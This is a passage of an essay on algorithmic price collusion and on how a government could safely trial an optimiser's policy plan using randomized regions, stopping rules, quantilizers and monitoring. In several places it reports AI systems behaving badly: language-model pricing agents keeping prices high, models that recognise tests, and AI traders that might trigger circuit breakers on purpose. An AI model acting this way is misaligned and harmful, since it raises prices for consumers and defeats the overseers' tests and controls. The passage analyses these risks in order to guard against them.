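German petrol stations provide evidence from a real market. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened to their margins after pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in behaviour, for example in how often a station changed its price and how fast it reacted to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such measures changed within four weeks, and about 20% of stations qualified.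 Adopters might also have had better managers, so to separate the software's effect from such differences, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted.

Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, report in a summary that adoption raised margins by about 15%. Stations without a local competitor saw no such increase. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted, reaching almost 40% above those in markets where none had. In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) found that this rise began only about a year after every station in the market had adopted, which is consistent with the programs needing time to learn. The researchers had no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any company.

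### What a reviewer of one program could have seen

A reviewer who examined one station's software before it was switched on would have found a goal of higher profit and a rule for learning, but nothing about punishing rivals, if it worked like the simulated programs. A trial at one of two competing stations would also have missed the problem, because margins stayed the same until the second station adopted such software too. To find the problem, the reviewer would have had to run the trained program against a rival that cuts its price, as Clark and Ershov suggest regulators do, or follow margins across the whole market for more than a year.

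Testing for punishment doesn't always work either. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that prices can approach the monopoly level when neither program punishes the other. Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to make, and buyers take the cheaper offer at any price up to €100. One seller charges €49 half the time and €100 the other half, whatever its rival does. The other seller's program learns which price earns it the most. At €48 it would always make the sale and earn €48. At €99 it would make the sale half the time and earn €49.50 on average, so it settles on €99. Both sellers profit, and buyers pay €74 on average, although competition should have brought the price close to zero.

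An audit of the sellers' data can detect this. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a statistical test that, in simplified form, measures how much more a seller would have earned by replacing each price it charged with some other price. In the example, the program that learned €99 passes, but its rival fails because it could have made a sale at €98 whenever it charged €100 and sold nothing. If both sellers pass over a long enough period, average prices approach the competitive level, so a regulator needs data from both. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) extends the test to sellers who have not tried every price.

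Language models make it even less useful to inspect a program alone. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, October 2026) reports experiments in a market where the cheapest seller makes every sale. Most ordinary learning programs ended up near the competitive price. Language model agents could keep prices high when they saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round. When they instead saw a summary of their own profits and chose a mix of prices for the next 25 rounds, competition pushed prices down. The paper concludes that an auditor who looks only at the model and its prompt will miss how the firm set up the agent, which also affects prices.

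High prices are not inevitable. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that they are harder to sustain when agents differ in patience or in how much data they have on rivals' past prices. But *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) calls the evidence that pricing algorithms raise prices in practice "substantial", citing studies of Amazon sellers as well as German petrol.

Collusion law mostly targets explicit agreements. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that programs that reach the same result without an agreement may be acting legally. The largest recent case, against the American rent-pricing company RealPage, is easier to handle legally because it concerns shared data. The US Justice Department alleged that RealPage's software set rents using private information from competing landlords. ProPublica reports that, according to prosecutors, one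 landlord raised rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting the software. A settlement that the department proposed in November 2025 would stop the software from using rivals' private data to set rents, let it train on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old, and require a monitor.

Renters had also sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court has approved the settlements in that case. Other claims continue, including those brought by states (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*) and a DC case whose March 2027 trial date a judge has cancelled (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*). The first lawsuits date from late 2022, so renters waited about four years for a remedy. A region that wants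 to protect its tenants sooner has to monitor rents itself.

### A procedure for the region

Suppose the national government finds a number of similar regions that are willing to try the plan. It could proceed as follows:

1. Limit how far each step moves the levers, for example to half of the recommended change.
2. Start with changes that officials can undo, such as fares and fees, and leave closures until last.
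3. Choose at random which regions start now and which wait.
4. Before the start, write down which outcomes to measure, including those the objective doesn't count.
5. Decide in advance which results will stop the plan, and who has the power to stop it.

Choosing the regions at random helps separate the plan's effects from those of events such as a recession in the third year, which would hit both groups. The government should assign whole markets to one group or the other, since a trial at single petrol stations would have missed the rise in margins. It should also leave some distance between the groups, or patients from one region will fill the clinics of the next.

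The order of the steps affects what officials can see. If the region raises the hospital parking charge in the first year, cuts the rural buses in the second and shortens clinic hours in the third, missed appointments won't rise until the third year, and officials might blame only the shorter clinic hours. Similarly, if the childcare subsidy and the training grant start in different years, the first year won't show the €50 gain from combining them.

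A stopping rule has to allow for repeated checks of the data. Suppose officials check results every quarter for five years, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm over the 20 checks is about 25%. It would be 64% if the checks were independent, but each one reuses the earlier data. Setting each check's false alarm rate at 0.25% keeps the total below 5%, but delays the discovery of real harm. The government could apply the strict standard before expanding the plan and a looser one before pausing it, since a needless pause usually does less harm than a year of missed appointments.

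### How many regions a trial needs

Suppose that, without the plan, average household incomes in similar regions would drift apart by the end of the trial with a standard deviation of €600. For an 80% chance of detecting a gain, with a 5% false alarm rate, the usual formula is

regions in each group = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ gain)².

After shrinkage, the full plan should add about €600 per household, or an average of €6 for each lever.

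| What the trial tests | Expected gain per household | Regions in each group | Regions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full plan | €600 | 16 | 32 |
| Half of every change | €300 | 64 | 128 |
| A tenth of every change | €60 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| One lever | €6 | 160,000 | 320,000 |

One lever has a hundredth of the plan's effect, so detecting that effect takes 100² = 10,000 times as many regions. Testing all 100 levers in separate trials would take 32 million regions. Setting every lever at random in every region would let each region provide evidence about all 100 levers, but would still take 320,000 regions, more than any country has.

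The table also shows that smaller steps are safer but harder to evaluate. Even the half-way plan could be hard to evaluate. If a loss missing from the world model cuts the plan's real gain to about €140, as in the earlier example, a trial in 128 regions would measure that gain with a standard error of €106 and could easily show no gain.

Large harms are much easier to detect. If missed appointments normally vary between regions by 2,000 a year, the formula gives about two regions per group to detect an increase of 6,000. In practice a handful would be enough, provided that somebody counts bookings as well as appointments, in case patients have stopped booking. A trial far too small to confirm the gain can still give a good warning of this kind of harm.

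A test of the whole plan cannot show which levers to keep. A gain of €600 might consist of a €1,000 gain from 60 levers and a €400 loss from the other 40. The test also doesn't show who lost out, unless officials measure poorer households and remote villages separately. As a compromise, officials can divide the levers into four packages, keeping together those that are likely to interact, and switch each package on or off at random in each region. If each package adds €150, this takes 512 regions, 16 times as many as testing the plan as a whole but far fewer than testing every lever.

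### Picking at random from the better plans

A limit on the size of each step still lets the optimiser choose the most extreme plan within that limit. A *quantilizer*, which the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, searches less hard. Officials first describe a range of plans they trust and how likely each one is, perhaps based on what past governments have done. This is the trusted distribution. The quantilizer then picks at random from the highest-scoring fraction *q* of those plans. In return, it gives a guarantee:

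expected harm ≤ expected harm of a random trusted plan ÷ *q*.

This holds because the selection makes no plan more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was before. If random trusted plans cause two extra missed appointments a year on average, a pick from the top 1% causes at most 200 on average. The guarantee covers any harm that one can count from zero upwards, including harms nobody has thought of. The method is also easy to use. One draws 1,000 trusted plans, scores them all and picks one of the top ten at random.

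To see the drawback, suppose officials trust plans that move each of the region's 100 levers by a tenth of the full change, up or down at random. Suppose also that one in 10,000 such plans does serious harm. The table uses the same levers and errors as the earlier example without interactions.

| Plan chosen | Highest possible chance of serious harm | Predicted gain | Gain after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
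| Any trusted plan, at random | 0.01% | €0 | €0 |
| From the top 10% | 0.1% | €2.5m | €1.2m |
| From the top 1% | 1% | €3.8m | €1.9m |
| From the top 0.1% | 10% | €4.8m | €2.4m |
| The single best | 100% | €11.3m | €5.6m |

Picking from the top 1% gives up two-thirds of what the best plan of this size would bring, and the full recommended plan is expected to bring €56m. That is a lot to give up if the recommended plan is safe. The guarantee also depends on the trusted plans still being as safe as they were. A rent subsidy that did no harm ten years ago might do harm now if landlords have since installed pricing software.

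### What a trial can miss

A trial may end before the harm begins. A six-month trial of pricing software in every petrol station in a town would probably have shown no harm, because margins took a year to rise. According to Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2019), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a typical developed country has a financial crisis every 43 years, so a five-year trial has only about an 11% chance of including one. They also stress that a long calm encourages people to take more risks, so good results in the early years may make a crisis more likely.

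Other effects appear only when everyone takes part. If a few regions train more care workers, the new workers can find jobs in neighbouring regions, but if every region does it, the new workers compete with one another. Chiodo and Müller give an example from electricity. One company can safely switch on its customers' car chargers and appliances at 2 a.m., when demand is low, but if every company's software picks the same moment, the surge could cause blackouts.

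A temporary trial is also subject to the Lucas critique. Parents may not give up a job to retrain if the childcare subsidy might end next year, so the trial would understate the effect of a permanent subsidy. Software may also behave differently during a trial. Brunnermeier points out that if a model can recognise a test, passing it is weaker evidence of how the model will behave later.

Stopping a plan doesn't always undo its effects. If the new fees close the ferry and its owner sells the boat, lowering the fees won't bring the service back. The region could pay the owner to keep the boat until the trial ends, and count that payment as a cost of the trial.

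### Systems faster than the people watching them

Quarterly checks are too infrequent for a system that can do its damage within an hour. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped push American share indices down by about 9%, and they recovered almost completely, all within 36 minutes. On 1 August 2012, a technician at the trading firm Knight Capital forgot to copy over a piece of code. The firm's software kept repeating completed orders, and the firm lost $460 million in 45 minutes.

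Automatic limits can act faster than people, and stock exchanges already use *circuit breakers*, which halt trading after a sharp fall. Brunnermeier agrees that these have helped, but warns that AI traders could learn to trigger a halt on purpose or profit from the reopening. An off switch may be worse, because so much trading depends on the software that turning it off could itself cause a crisis. Requiring a person to approve large decisions can also fail, because people approve requests without checking them when the requests come too often or are too hard to understand.

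Brunnermeier's main concern is *asymmetric understanding*, in which AI agents can predict people but people cannot predict the agents. A central bank's speeches and past decisions are all available as training data, while the bank may have no idea why its markets moved. More finely tuned rules give these agents more openings to exploit, so Brunnermeier prefers simple, strict rules, even though they are less efficient in normal times. He also favours separate markets where people can keep trading if the automated ones fail. He describes this as an extreme scenario worth preparing for, and expects the benefits of AI in finance to outweigh the risks.

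If this is right, it counts against a plan with 100 finely adjusted levers in a place where landlords, nurseries and employers use their own AI agents. Those agents could exploit each lever, perhaps by splitting a building project in two to stay under a fee threshold, so a seven-lever plan would give them fewer opportunities. The government may also want to keep the exact stopping rule from companies that could push a monitored figure over the limit, although the public would then find it harder to hold officials to that rule.

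Somebody also has to watch the systems as a group. Chiodo and Müller propose a register of automated systems, licences for the people who build and use them, and monitoring of the systems' behaviour. They note that halving the number of systems cuts the number of possible interactions to about a quarter. Going from 20 systems to ten, for example, reduces the number of pairs from 190 to 45. The region could begin by asking its landlords, nurseries and petrol stations which pricing software they use. It could then compare rents, fees and margins in places where all the competitors use such software with those in places where only some do.
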